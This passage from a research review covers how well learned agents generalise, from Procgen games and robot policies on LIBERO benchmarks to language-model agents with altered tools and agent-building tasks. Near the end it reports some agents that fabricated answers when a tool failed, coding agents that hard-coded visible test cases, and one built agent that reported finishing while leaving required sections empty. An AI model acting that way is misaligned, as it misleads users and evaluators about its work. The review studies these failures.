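| 8 million steps, sampled actions | 4.42 | 2.88 | 1.54 |
| 8 million steps, likeliest action | 1.16 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
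| 25 million steps, sampled actions | 6.94 | 3.00 | 3.94 |

Among the trained agents, those that played worst have the smallest gap, and they score below random play on both sets of levels. The agents that trained longest have the largest gap, 3.94. This gap clearly comes from their much better scores on the training levels, since their held-out score stayed at the level of random play. Other settings changed along with the length of training, so the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

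Random play also has a small gap of 0.39, which is compatible with zero given a standard error of about 0.34. If the held-out levels are harder for random play, part of a trained agent's gap would reflect their difficulty. A tester can allow for this by subtracting the random-play score on the same levels from each of the agent's scores before taking the difference. For the agents with 8 million steps and sampled actions, this reduces the gap from 1.54 to (4.42 − 3.54) − (2.88 − 3.15) = 1.15.

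The choice of test levels adds more uncertainty. Procgen picks levels at random from the held-out set, and the selection changes each time unless the tester fixes the seed. Keshari compared the two network designs on heist after the longer training, testing the same agents on three draws of levels. The difference in held-out scores was statistically significant with one draw (*p* = 0.028) but not with another (*p* = 0.27).

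Beating random play is a low bar. In dodgeball, the trained agents scored 1.09 on held-out levels, clearly above the 0.47 for random play but about the same as a policy that trained without seeing the screen. That policy's score is the zero point of the standard Procgen scale, on which the agents scored −0.02. Keshari had no scripted or strong reference to mark the upper end.

The agents had also trained for less time than usual. After 8 million steps, their average held-out score was 0.19 on the standard scale, where 1 is the best expected performance. The result for heist may still hold more widely. Keshari notes that the held-out score for heist in the original Procgen experiments finished near 2, below the 3.15 that random play scored here, though those experiments used a different testing procedure.

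### Sampled actions and likeliest actions

The rule for choosing actions can affect an agent's score more than whether it has seen the levels in training. Many training methods, including PPO, produce a policy that assigns a probability to every action, and the agent samples its actions from these probabilities during training. A tester can keep this sampling or have the agent always take the most likely action, which is often called greedy play.

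Keshari tested the same agents on the same held-out levels under both rules:

| Game | Random play | Sampled actions | Likeliest action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starpilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 |
| Fruitbot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 |
| Coinrun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 |

In miner, the agents scored five times as much as random play when they sampled their actions, but only about half the random-play score when they took the most likely action. Both results held in all six training runs. In fruitbot, the agents scored higher when they took the most likely action, also in all six runs, so no fixed correction can convert one kind of score into the other.

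A DoorKey example illustrates how greedy play might score below random play. Suppose the agent faces a wall, and its policy gives a 40% chance of moving forward, 30% of turning left and 30% of turning right. Moving forward changes nothing, so an agent without memory receives the same observation again. If it always takes the most likely action, it pushes against the wall until time runs out. If it samples, the chance that it has not turned after five steps is 0.4⁵, or about 1%.

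Keshari considers this kind of repetition a plausible cause but did not isolate it. Another possible cause is that several of the 15 actions do the same thing. In miner, three actions all move the agent left. If a policy gave 20% to each of them and 40% to digging elsewhere, greedy play would choose digging, even though moving left has a total probability of 60%. Keshari tested this by adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing. Scores did not improve significantly in any of the eight games, which counts against this explanation, although the grouping of actions was only approximate.

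The choice of rule also affected the first ALFWorld agent, which normally searched for alternative wordings when a command failed. With this search, it completed 40% of seen games and 37% of unseen ones. Without it, the agent tended to repeat the failed command and completed 19% and 22%. The search therefore raised the scores by 21 and 15 points, and turned a three-point advantage on unseen games into a three-point advantage on seen games.

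These results complicate the common advice to switch off exploratory actions before a test. A deep Q-network's learned policy is to take the highest-valued action, so the advice suits it. But when an agent has learned probabilities for its actions, always taking the most probable one can replace the learned policy with a much worse one.

### What twelve codebases do

Papers often omit how the agent chose its actions in a test, but the code may show it. Keshari examined the public code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025 and recorded the file and line behind each finding.

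Eleven of the twelve projects test agents on held-out levels. The other trains on the full range of levels and has no held-out test. All eleven sample actions when testing agents that learn action probabilities, but only two set this explicitly in the test code. In three others, sampling is a default that is never overridden, and in the remaining six, the test reuses the sampling code from training.

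Those six projects also measure test scores during training. They report a running average over recent episodes, during which the policy keeps changing, so the score doesn't describe any single version of the agent. The agent doesn't learn from the held-out levels, and the training scores are measured the same way, so the training and test scores are at least comparable.

The audit found that in nine of the eleven projects the rule came from a default or from the training code, so a reader can't assume that anyone checked how it affected the reported gap. This does not show that any published number is wrong. The audit covers only the released code, and the researchers may have used other scripts for their papers. Keshari did not measure how far the running averages differ from the scores of a frozen policy. Sampling is also defensible, and it gave the higher scores in miner, coinrun and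 heist.

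## Robot policies tested again under changed conditions

A vision-language-action (VLA) policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the salad dressing and place it in the basket", and outputs movements for a robot. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then fine-tune it to imitate recorded demonstrations of each task. Many of these policies succeed in more than 95% of episodes on LIBERO, the most widely used simulated test. When researchers moved the objects or changed the goal, the success rates of several leading policies fell to zero or near zero.

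### How close LIBERO's test is to its training data

LIBERO has 130 simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 50 human demonstrations of each. Most papers report results for 40 of them, in four groups of ten that vary the spatial layout, the objects, the goals and the length of the task. The standard test runs 50 episodes of each task, or 2,000 in all.

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test reuses the training tasks. The instruction, objects, background and goal stay the same, and only the objects' starting positions shift, by amounts too small to notice. The test is therefore matched on every feature and comes close to replaying the training cases.

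Their own benchmark, also called LIBERO-PRO, changes one feature at a time. It can alter the look of the objects, swap their positions, reword the instruction, set a new goal in a familiar scene, or move the task to a different environment. *ThinkWorld* (Kim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compiled scores for several policies, including its own. The last row below comes from *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026), which reported the highest LIBERO-PRO score for a VLA policy in November 2026.

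| Policy | Standard LIBERO | Object look | Position | Wording | Goal | Environment | Mean of the five changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 93.0% | 0.0% | 97.3% | 0.0% | 68.0% | 51.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 38.8% | 44.0% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| VLA-JEPA | 97.2% | 80.4% | 3.5% | 97.2% | 20.8% | 41.0% | 48.5% |
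| ThinkWorld | 97.3% | 73.3% | 18.2% | 93.9% | 31.9% | 60.9% | 55.6% |
| RageVLA | 96% | 72% | 59% | 93% | 52% | 86% | 72% |

The last four policies score within 1.5 points of one another on the standard test, but their scores with moved objects range from 3.5% to 59%. OpenVLA's standard score is lower than its scores with altered objects or reworded instructions. Those OpenVLA scores probably come from separate evaluations, so the differences between them would not measure the effect of the changes.

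OpenVLA has a mean of 52% in the last column even though it solves no cases with moved objects or a new goal. The mean also depends on which tests are included. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026) averages only the position and goal tests, on which π0.5 scores 11.0% and the paper's own policy 45.0%. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) leaves out only the environment test, and π0.5 then scores 53.4%, slightly ahead of that paper's policy at 51.1%.

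### The case that policies memorise

Zhou and colleagues argue that high scores on the standard test mostly reflect memorised movements. When they replaced the salad dressing with alphabet soup, the policy picked up the soup. When they removed the dressing, it reached for the empty spot. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. A policy could put a bowl on the stove or turn the stove on, but it failed when one instruction asked for both.

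All 50 training demonstrations of a task use almost the same layout, so a familiar scene is often enough to indicate what to do, and training does little to make the policies use the instruction or identify the object. This also casts doubt on the high scores for altered objects and reworded instructions, because a policy can pass both tests by repeating a stored path, without recognising the object or understanding the sentence.

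At least one policy, π0.5, relies on more than memorisation. Singh and Kanjilal tested it on LIBERO's object tasks while moving the target progressively further from its usual place. Its success rate was 100% with no shift, 91% at 7 cm, 59.5% at 14 cm, 10.5% at 28 cm and zero at 35 cm. A policy that only replayed a memorised path would probably miss an object moved 14 cm, so π0.5 must make some use of what it sees.

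### Whether each change is a fair test

A drop in score is evidence about generalisation only if the changed case still tests the same skill, and some LIBERO-PRO cases do not. The most serious problem is in the goal test, where the new instruction is written inside the task file but the file's name still contains the old one. The usual testing programs take the instruction from the name, so the policy receives the old instruction while the simulator checks for the new goal, and a policy that obeys perfectly will fail. The same fault makes the wording test too easy, because the policy receives the original wording and repeats the standard test.

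Singh and Kanjilal could not determine which leaderboard scores have this fault. They cite an independent re-test, posted in an online issue thread, in which π0.5's score on new goals rose from 4% to 26% when the policy received the new instruction.

The correction could change how policies compare. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 27-billion-parameter reasoning model to control a simulated arm by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. The model scored 74.4% on standard LIBERO, far below π0.5, but averaged 62.1% on four of the LIBERO-PRO changes, ahead of π0.5 at 53.3%. This lead comes entirely from new goals, where the model scored 57.4% and π0.5 scored 0.75%. On the other three changes, π0.5 averaged about 71% and the model about 64%. If π0.5 had scored 26% on new goals, its overall average would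 have been about 60%, and the model's lead would have shrunk from nine points to between two and three.

Some changed cases in LIBERO-PRO are impossible to complete. The benchmark includes files for shifting the target object by up to 35 cm. At the largest shift in one direction, the object starts beyond the arm's reach in five of the ten tasks. At the largest shift in the other direction, the files move the basket off the table in four tasks. With the first of these shifts, RageVLA succeeded in 44.5% of all episodes, but in 83% of the episodes that a policy could complete. The environment test leaves some other cases unchanged, because it moves each task to a living-room table, where five of the ten long tasks already take place.

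### When a changed case is familiar

Whether a case is unseen depends on the policy's training as well as on the test. Singh and Kanjilal trained RageVLA on 132,610 episodes generated by rearranging LIBERO's demonstrations. Objects could appear almost anywhere within reach, tasks moved to other rooms and tables, and each instruction had 20 paraphrases. They took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but RageVLA had still trained on moved objects, while policies trained on the original demonstrations had not. RageVLA's score of 59% with swapped positions therefore shows that varied training helps, but it doesn't show that a policy can learn to handle new positions from fixed layouts. Singh and Kanjilal did not vary the objects' colours or textures, and RageVLA scores 24 points below π0.5 with altered objects.

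RageVLA receives a list of detected objects and their positions along with the camera images. On the object tasks, removing the list made no difference in the original layouts, where success stayed at 96.5%. After objects had swapped places, removing it cut success from 96.5% to 69%. A matched test, which uses only the original layouts, could therefore have missed the benefit of the list. The policy did rely on the list in the original layouts when it was available, because success there fell to 21.5% when the researchers gave each object another object's position and left the images unchanged.

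Results on another benchmark show how much the training data can matter. RoboTwin 2.0 has 50 simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, each with clean scenes and randomised ones. Sidorov, Kornilov and colleagues (2026), in *GreenWAM*, list published scores for a policy called Fast-WAM under two kinds of training:

| Training demonstrations per task | Clean scenes | Randomised scenes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 clean | 77.8% | 1.9% |
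| 50 clean and 500 randomised | 91.9% | 91.8% |

Variety isn't the only difference between the two versions of Fast-WAM, because the second also had eleven times as many demonstrations. Its score still shows that the randomised scenes are solvable, so their difficulty explains little of the first version's sharp drop in score.

In ASPIRE, a language model writes a program for each task and debugs it on practice layouts, instead of relying on learned movements. Singh and Kanjilal report that ASPIRE comes close to full success on the position and goal tests with its strongest language model. Its scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because it uses its own test layouts and additional information about depth and object outlines.

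### How task counts shape a LIBERO-Plus score

LIBERO-Plus is a larger set of variations on the LIBERO tasks. It has 10,030 cases, each normally run once, and covers seven kinds of change: camera position, the robot's starting pose, instruction wording, lighting, background, sensor noise and object layout. Policies with nearly equal scores on LIBERO can score very differently on LIBERO-Plus. Sidorov and colleagues report that Fast-WAM scored 97.6% on LIBERO and 49.1% on LIBERO-Plus. *SimpleMemVLA* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports 97.5% and 78.4% for a policy that receives a video of the previous half minute.

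They also divide the second figure by the benchmark's five levels of difficulty:

| Difficulty level | Cases | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,644 | 90.5% |
| 2 | 2,202 | 88.1% |
| 3 | 2,094 | 83.4% |
| 4 | 1,886 | 74.3% |
| 5 | 2,083 | 56.3% |

The pooled rate for these cases is 78.2%. Another 121 cases have no level. If half of the cases were at level 1 and the other levels kept their relative sizes, the same policy would score 83%, compared with 70% if half were at level 5. The levels come from the accuracy of four reference models, so the decline shows that SimpleMemVLA does worse on the cases where those models did worse. It does not measure how far each case is from the training data.

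The number of cases also differs between kinds of change. SimpleMemVLA scores about 96% to 97% with new lighting or backgrounds, which have the fewest cases (1,142 and 1,076), and about 68% to 69% with new starting poses or instructions, which have more than 1,500 each. Its score pooled over all cases, 78.4%, is therefore lower than the plain mean of its seven rates, 79.9%. Papers do not always make clear which they report. Kim and colleagues list ThinkWorld's LIBERO-Plus score of 71.7% under "Avg.", but that figure matches the pooled score, and the mean of ThinkWorld's seven rates is 73.4%.

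A small change in the overall score can hide gains under some conditions and losses under others. The method in *JevVLA* (2026) raised a policy's overall score by 1.5 points, but its effect ranged from a gain of 3.6 points with new camera positions to a loss of 2.0 points with new backgrounds. Some papers run only part of the benchmark, which makes their scores less precise. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) uses a 15% sample (1,506 cases), which widens the 95% margin of error for a score near 78% from less than one point to about two.

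*RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another policy's score fell from 96.75% on LIBERO to 80.03% on LIBERO-Plus, but cautions that the seven categories of change differ in difficulty and composition. Yin and colleagues found that in six of the seven categories, the official instruction ends with a label for the change, such as "table 1", so a test of new backgrounds also slightly changes the wording of the instruction.

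### Harder levels made of different tasks

Comparing levels of difficulty is harder when each level contains different tasks. For *MANIPSCOPE*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) built 48 new scenes that reuse objects and skills from RoboTwin 2.0. The nine scenes at level 1 change one requirement. The 29 at level 2 add a further distinction or a second action, and the ten at level 3 combine several constraints or actions that depend on each other. The researchers ran twelve RoboTwin-trained policies for 100 episodes per scene.

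Every policy's average success rate fell from each level to the next. X-WAM was best at level 1 with 67.0%, G0.5 at level 2 with 44.5% and LingBot-VA at level 3 with 26.4%. The researchers warn that they assigned the levels by hand and that the levels do not isolate a single source of difficulty. Half of the scenes at level 3, but none at level 1, belong to a family that mixes several kinds of requirement. In the family that tests spatial relations, LingBot-VA scored 56.5% at level 1, 16.0% at level 2 and 53.0% at level 3, though level 3 has only one such scene.

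The mix of tasks can greatly affect a policy's success rate. One comparison of policies with language-model agents used 240 selected episodes. In 84 of them, the wording given to two of the agents differed from the wording given to the policies. The policy G0.5 succeeded in 60% of those 84 episodes and 37% of the other 156. The agents' wording could not have affected G0.5, so the 23-point difference mainly reflects which tasks fell into each group.

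Li and colleagues also tested whether the policies were following instructions. In ten scenes, they repeatedly started from the same positions and asked for each candidate object in turn. Ten of the policies followed every instruction from only 3.9% of 1,000 starting positions. Picking objects at random would achieve 16%, since the chance of getting every instruction right is 1 in 4 with two objects and 1 in 27 with three. The policies did worse than this because, from 68% of the starting positions, they moved the same object first whatever the instruction was. An agent using the language model GPT-6 followed every instruction from 44 of 50 starting positions, so the requests were feasible.

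Missing skills do not explain the policies' failure, since nine of the ten could complete at least nine of the ten related training tasks in 70% or more of episodes. The new scenes do not explain it either. On unmodified training tasks, five of six policies never moved the blue block first in a total of 100 attempts when instructed to do so. A high success rate in the new scenes may only mean that the target was the object the policies tended to move anyway. The average success rate was 77.0% in a scene where the target was the smaller of two blocks and 1.2% in one where it was the block on a plate.

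### Trials on real robots

Tests on real robots have far fewer episodes, so the averaging method and chance matter more. Kim and colleagues compared ThinkWorld with three other policies on a two-armed robot that had to match colours, hang cups and sort objects. They fine-tuned each policy on demonstrations, then tested it in familiar settings and in settings with new colours, objects, surroundings or required movements, with five trials per setting. The table gives successes out of trials, with the familiar settings first in each pair.

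| Policy | Colour matching | Cup hanging | Sorting | All familiar | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 18/30, 11/30 | 9/15, 1/15 | 4/15, 1/15 | 31/60 | 13/60 |
| MolmoAct2 | 24/30, 8/30 | 11/15, 14/15 | 12/15, 3/15 | 47/60 | 25/60 |
| LaWAM | 16/30, 8/30 | 9/15, 12/15 | 4/15, 4/15 | 29/60 | 24/60 |
| ThinkWorld | 30/30, 24/30 | 15/15, 15/15 | 15/15, 13/15 | 60/60 | 52/60 |

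Diffusion Policy succeeded in 44 of 120 trials, a pooled rate of 36.7%, but the average of its six success rates is 32.8%. The pooled rate is higher because colour matching, at which Diffusion Policy did relatively well, makes up half of the trials but only two of the six rates. MolmoAct2 did relatively poorly at colour matching, so its pooled rate of 60.0% is lower than its average of 62.2%. Both calculations combine familiar and changed settings, which hides the fall in Diffusion Policy's success rate from 52% in familiar settings to 22% in changed ones.

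The familiar settings would also give a misleading comparison between Diffusion Policy and LaWAM. Diffusion Policy had two more successes there, which could easily be due to chance, but LaWAM had 11 more in the changed settings. That 11-success difference is about 2.2 standard errors if all the trials are independent. Trials in the same setting probably have similar outcomes, though, so the evidence is weaker than that.

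MolmoAct2 hung cups more often in the changed settings than in the familiar ones. With 15 trials in each group, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. But LaWAM also did better with the changed cups, so those settings may have been easier for some policies. Training a policy on the changed settings would have helped separate difficulty from unfamiliarity, but Kim and colleagues did not do this.

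Sidorov and colleagues tested GreenWAM on a humanoid robot and kept the results for familiar and changed conditions separate. The robot had to put a bottle and a cap in a bag and then lift the bag, following five instructions in a row. Each policy attempted 45 instructions in nine familiar scenes and 25 in five scenes with objects or conditions that the researchers had kept out of its fine-tuning.

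| Starting model | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|
| GreenWAM | 95.6% (43/45) | 84.0% (21/25) |
| Cosmos 3 Edge | 88.9% (40/45) | 80.0% (20/25) |
| π0.5 | 84.4% (38/45) | 76.0% (19/25) |

GreenWAM has the highest success rate in both columns and the largest drop between them, at 11.6 points compared with 8.9 and 8.4. Its lead in the changed scenes is only one or two instructions. The robot carried out the five instructions in each scene without a reset, so an early mistake could affect later ones. The 25 results from the changed scenes come from only five separate runs.

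## Language-model agents given unfamiliar tools, applications and tasks

A language-model agent writes text that a program turns into actions, such as a request to a mapping service or a line of code. The model gets general abilities from pre-training, in which it learns to predict text from a very large collection. The agent can then learn a new task in several ways. Further training changes the model itself, through imitation of recorded solutions or reinforcement learning. Other systems leave the model unchanged and store notes, programs or records of past attempts that it can read later. A developer or another agent can also revise the instructions and code around the model until the agent handles a set of example cases.

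### What counts as unseen after pre-training

A tester who trains a grid-world agent from scratch knows every key colour it has seen, but usually doesn't know what text a language model was pre-trained on. Even if an application is missing from the later training data, its manual may have been on the public web for years. "Unseen" therefore normally means only that a kind of case did not occur in training after pre-training. As Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn2Play Bench*, an agent that improves on a familiar task may have learned a rule from its attempts or recalled something from pre-training.

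Testers can reduce this uncertainty by inventing material. Li, Qiu and colleagues wrote games with made-up rules. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a set of tools for looking up places in Beijing and replaced the places' names and phone numbers with random strings, so that a model could not answer from memory. Similar games or tools may still have appeared in a model's pre-training data.

### Changing one feature of the tools at a time

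Lv, Wu and colleagues' agent has 12 tools, which find a place's coordinates, phone number or district, measure distances and calculate ticket prices. Each question takes one to six steps. To find a location from a phone number, for example, the agent looks up the name for that number and then the coordinates for that name. The researchers trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter model on 6,050 examples, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning, and tested both on 880 questions about other places. They then changed the questions, the tools, the tools' replies or the whole subject.

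The table gives accuracy at the end of training, with the change in percentage points in brackets. When the researchers altered two or three tools in separate tests, the figure is the average across those tests.

| Change | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Question phrased indirectly | 78.3% (−4.0) | 74.8% (−16.6) |
| Question surrounded by irrelevant text | 75.2% (−7.0) | 61.0% (−30.3) |
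| New keyword in the format for calling tools | 81.6% (−0.7) | 92.4% (+1.0) |
| Tool name replaced by a synonym | 78.5% (−3.8) | 90.3% (−1.1) |
| Tool name replaced by a random code | 65.2% (−17.1) | 86.0% (−5.3) |
| Old name kept for a tool that now does something else | 49.8% (−32.5) | 68.7% (−22.7) |
| Replies in a different format | 82.2% (−0.1) | 90.5% (−0.9) |
| Tool returns nothing | 55.2% (−27.0) | 62.5% (−28.9) |
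| Tool returns an error | 55.3% (−27.0) | 67.7% (−23.6) |
| Reply names a replacement tool | 57.3% (−24.9) | 89.1% (−2.2) |
| Different discount in the price tool | 72.7% (−9.6) | 92.4% (+1.1) |
| Order of dependent lookups reversed | 39.7% (−42.6) | 43.6% (−47.7) |
| Medical facilities instead of general places | 59.2% (−23.1) | 87.8% (−3.5) |

Neither agent had much trouble with cosmetic changes to formats. The agent trained by imitation relied heavily on tool names. When a reply contained an instruction to use a different tool or setting, it often carried on as if the original call had worked. The agent trained by reinforcement learning usually followed such instructions, but it was much worse at handling changes to the question. Both agents tended to use the old order of lookups even when the tool descriptions gave the new one.

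Pooling makes some of these losses look smaller, because the researchers altered one tool at a time but scored all 880 questions, including those an agent could answer without that tool.

Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness declines as training continues, because accuracy on changed cases falls further behind accuracy on unchanged ones. For imitation, most of this widening gap comes from improvement on the unchanged cases. Between a quarter of the way through training and the end, accuracy on unchanged questions rose from 65.6% to 82.3%. Accuracy with random codes for tool names rose from 48.6% to 65.2%, so the gap stayed at 17 points. When a tool returned nothing, accuracy rose by 11 points and the gap grew from 22 to 27 points. Accuracy also rose under most of the other changes, but it fell from 84.7% to 75.2% when irrelevant text surrounded the question, and it fell slightly with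 indirect phrasing and with a different discount.

In another test, a necessary tool failed and nothing could replace it, so the correct response was to decline to answer. The agent trained by imitation declined in 0.2% of cases. The one trained by reinforcement learning often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer. Every training question had an answer, so declining was never the correct response during training.

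The researchers then trained new agents by imitation with altered examples making up 30% of the data. Refusals rose to 99.6%, and the relative loss of accuracy from a misleading tool name fell from 50% to 4%. Adding only examples of fatal errors raised refusals almost as much, but the relative loss from a misleading name was still 39%. The altered examples therefore helped mainly with the problems they resembled. Because the new agents had trained on similar problems, their scores are weaker evidence of how they would handle a kind of change missing from their training.

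### Training in one environment and testing in others

*Paying Less Generalization Tax* used reinforcement learning to train an eight-billion-parameter model in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three, so nearly everything changed at once between training and testing. The environments were ALFWorld, the online shop WebShop, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and the simulated science laboratory SciWorld.

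| Training environment | Gain there, in points | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | 60.6 | | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 28.7 | 17.0% | | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 35.7 | 20.0% | 34.0% | | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 20.2 | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | |

Training raised success in its own environment every time and lowered it in all twelve tests elsewhere. To compare the training environments, the researchers ranked the agents on each test outside their training and added up the ranks. SciWorld came first, followed by Sokoban, WebShop and ALFWorld. (Another table in the paper gives 17.8% instead of 30.5% for ALFWorld training tested in WebShop, but the ranking would be the same.)

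Longer text descriptions of each situation and more steps per attempt during training were both associated with better results in other environments. Descriptions averaged about 1,600 characters in ALFWorld and 2,900 to 3,100 in the other training environments, while attempts averaged 34 steps in WebShop and 42 to 44 in the others. Realism did not seem to help. Agents trained on the abstract Sokoban puzzle did better in SciWorld than agents trained on ALFWorld's household chores, even though the chores more closely resemble SciWorld's laboratory work.

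With only four environments, many other properties could produce the same ranking, and the researchers call this evidence indicative. They also counted every failed attempt as 50 steps, so the second measure partly reflects how often the starting model failed.

The researchers tested the first property directly by adding irrelevant text to half of the training episodes, such as a monitor showing a shopping page in a household scene. For agents trained in WebShop, average success in the other three environments rose from 13.3% to 17.7%, close to the starting model's 18.0%. Agents trained in ALFWorld or Sokoban gained only about one point. Irrelevant text can therefore reduce the damage from narrow training, but its effect varied with the training environment. They did not test the number of steps in this way.

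In one of their comparisons, a matched test alone would have favoured the agent that did much worse in an unfamiliar environment. Starting from a model with less preparation, they trained agents in ALFWorld with and without written step-by-step reasoning. The agent without reasoning did slightly better in ALFWorld (77% compared with 73%) but much worse in WebShop (0.8% compared with 15.2%). Reasoning usually helped in unfamiliar environments, although agents trained in WebShop from the same starting model did slightly better elsewhere without it.

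Earlier training also makes it harder to call an environment "unseen" in this study. The starting model in the table had already practised on examples from ALFWorld, WebShop and SciWorld, so only Sokoban was absent from both stages. After training on Sokoban, this model's WebShop success fell from 38.3% to 34.0%, while the less prepared model's fell from 34.4% to 15.0%. But after training in WebShop, the better prepared model lost five points on Sokoban, and the other lost none. The earlier examples seem to have protected abilities in the environments they covered but made performance in the one they left out more fragile.

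### Stored skills and records of past attempts

An agent can also keep what it learns in files outside the model. A *skill* is a written procedure, sometimes with scripts or templates, that the agent can read when a similar task comes up. *SkillEvolBench* (Lei, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can write useful skills from their own experience. It has 180 tasks, in 30 families of six related tasks, which cover six areas of work, such as fixing code, processing data and scheduling.

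The agent first attempts three tasks from each family. After an attempt, a separate call to a language model may write or revise a skill, using a summary of what the agent did and feedback from the scoring program. The researchers then freeze the skill files and test the agent on the family's other three tasks. One embeds the familiar problem in a broader request, another offers a shortcut that passes superficial checks, and the third requires several skills together. The agent also repeats the original three tasks with the finished files, which tests it on training cases.

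Ten models were tested under several conditions. The table gives their average success rates with no stored files, with skills written from experience, and with condensed records of earlier attempts instead of skills.

| Test | No files | Written skills | Records of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks (repeated, if the agent has files) | 40.1% | 44.1% | 48.2% |
| Changed context | 38.3% | 37.0% | 42.4% |
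| Tempting shortcut | 43.7% | 38.3% | 44.7% |
| Combination of skills | 22.0% | 21.0% | 25.7% |
| All new tasks | 34.7% | 32.1% | 37.6% |

Written skills would have looked useful if the researchers had tested agents only on repeats of the original tasks. On new tasks, agents with skills did slightly worse than agents with no files, mostly because of the tasks with shortcuts. Records of attempts helped on every test. Lei and colleagues suggest that agents discard useful details when they turn an episode into a general procedure.

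The agents with no files had no stored experience of any task, so their 22% on combinations shows that these tasks are hard in themselves.

Each model attempted only 30 tasks of each new type, so one task is worth 3.3 percentage points and the results for single models are noisy. Claude Opus 4.6 with written skills gained ten points on the original tasks and lost ten on combinations, but that loss is only three tasks. Average success on new tasks differed by 42 points between the easiest and hardest areas of work, compared with about five points between the memory conditions. The models failed every combination task in communication and scheduling under every condition.

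### Games with invented rules

*Learn2Play Bench* contains 20 text games with hidden rules that agents are unlikely to know from pre-training. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. Agents play each game for five or ten episodes and may use their experience from earlier ones. Li and colleagues measure learning as the average score in the last two or three episodes minus the average in the first two or three, with scores scaled to be comparable across games.

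They also tested agents that forgot everything between episodes. Kimi K3 improved by 0.3 points without memory and by 16.9 with full records of earlier episodes. Claude Opus 5 got worse by 5.1 points without memory and improved by 11.4 with it. Pre-trained knowledge is available in every episode, so it can't easily explain an improvement that depends on the records. Full records worked better than written lessons for Kimi K3, but the two were about equal for Claude Opus 5. The advantage of records in Lei and colleagues' experiment may therefore not hold for every model.

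An agent can improve at a fixed game by repeating the moves that worked last time, so in half of the games the characters, objects or layout change between episodes while the rules stay the same. Li and colleagues also compared fixed and changing versions of the same game. Agents sometimes learned more slowly in the changing versions, and the slowdown tended to be larger for weaker models. This suggests that some of the progress in fixed games comes from remembering particular situations instead of learning the rules.

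An agent can learn a rule and still fail to use it well. In a game about an inn, one agent worked out which rooms were safe for which guests but did not plan ahead, and a later guest had no safe room.

### Agents built from a few examples

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents that build other agents. The coding agent receives a written description of what a customer wants and a few visible development cases, and can revise its work after feedback on those cases. The researchers then freeze the result and run it on held-out cases. In ten tasks the coding agent builds a new agent, in ten it adds features to an existing one, and in five it tries to raise an existing agent's score on a benchmark.

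For the first 20 tasks, builders get two development cases. The six held-out cases mix requirements shown in those two with others they leave out, although the written description covers them all. In the benchmark tasks, the development and held-out cases come from the same pool, so the held-out test is matched.

| Result | Development cases | Held-out cases |
|---|---|---|
| New agents: the 11 that scored 90 or more in development | at least 90 | 9.9 |
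| New agents: all ten tasks in a rerun with a longer time limit | 70.3 | 31.5 |
| Added features: one delivery with a perfect development score | 100 | 28.3 |
| Benchmark tasks: average gain over the original agent | 13.1 | 1.8 |

Choosing the version with the highest development score exaggerates that score, because the chosen version is more likely than the others to have been lucky. This affects the benchmark tasks, which use that version, and the first row of the table, which includes only high scorers. Chance therefore explains some of the difference, but the code also contains direct evidence of fitting to the examples. One new agent had its two development cases hard-coded. In a benchmark of office tasks, two builders used keywords to direct each task to instructions for the visible categories. Their agents gained 8 and 59 points on development cases and lost about 15 each on held-out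 ones. Wang and colleagues found fitting to visible cases in 14 of the 25 benchmark runs and in 13 of the 33 runs that delivered added features.

New agents can also fail because their software does not run. The researchers traced 270 held-out runs of new agents, and 157 (58%) failed a basic validity check, nearly always because the program crashed or ran out of time. These runs score zero however good the design is. Reading the code would not have revealed the problem. Excluding one weak builder, agents that scored zero had an average code rating of 44.2, close to the 45.8 for the others.

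Scores would still be low if every program ran. New agents averaged 11.2 out of 100 on held-out cases. If 58% of all their runs scored zero because the program failed to run, the rest averaged about 27. Failure to run and overfitting also overlap. An agent that scored 90 in development must have run on those cases, and a crash on a new input may come from fitting the program too closely to the examples.

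Some features were missing without causing a crash. In 28 of the 33 runs that delivered added features, at least one of them was absent, never used or incomplete. One software-documentation agent passed every validity check but left four of its five required sections empty in every held-out case and reported that it had finished.

Example cases still helped. In a smaller experiment with three builds per condition, agents for translating scientific PDFs scored 0 when the builder had no examples, 34 with two and 33 with four. For agents that made slides, the scores were 4, 34 and 15. Results also varied greatly between builds. The same coding agent built one feature for a tutoring program three times, with held-out scores of 33, 33 and 91.

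### Why new applications made little difference in AppWorld

AppWorld is a simulated collection of everyday applications, such as email, music and payments, in which agents complete tasks by writing code. *Learning and Reusing Policy Decompositions for Hierarchical Generalized Planning with LLM Agents* (Sohrabi, Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.2% success on AppWorld's normal tasks and only slightly less, 97.8%, on a harder set that includes applications absent from the training tasks, such as Gmail and Amazon.

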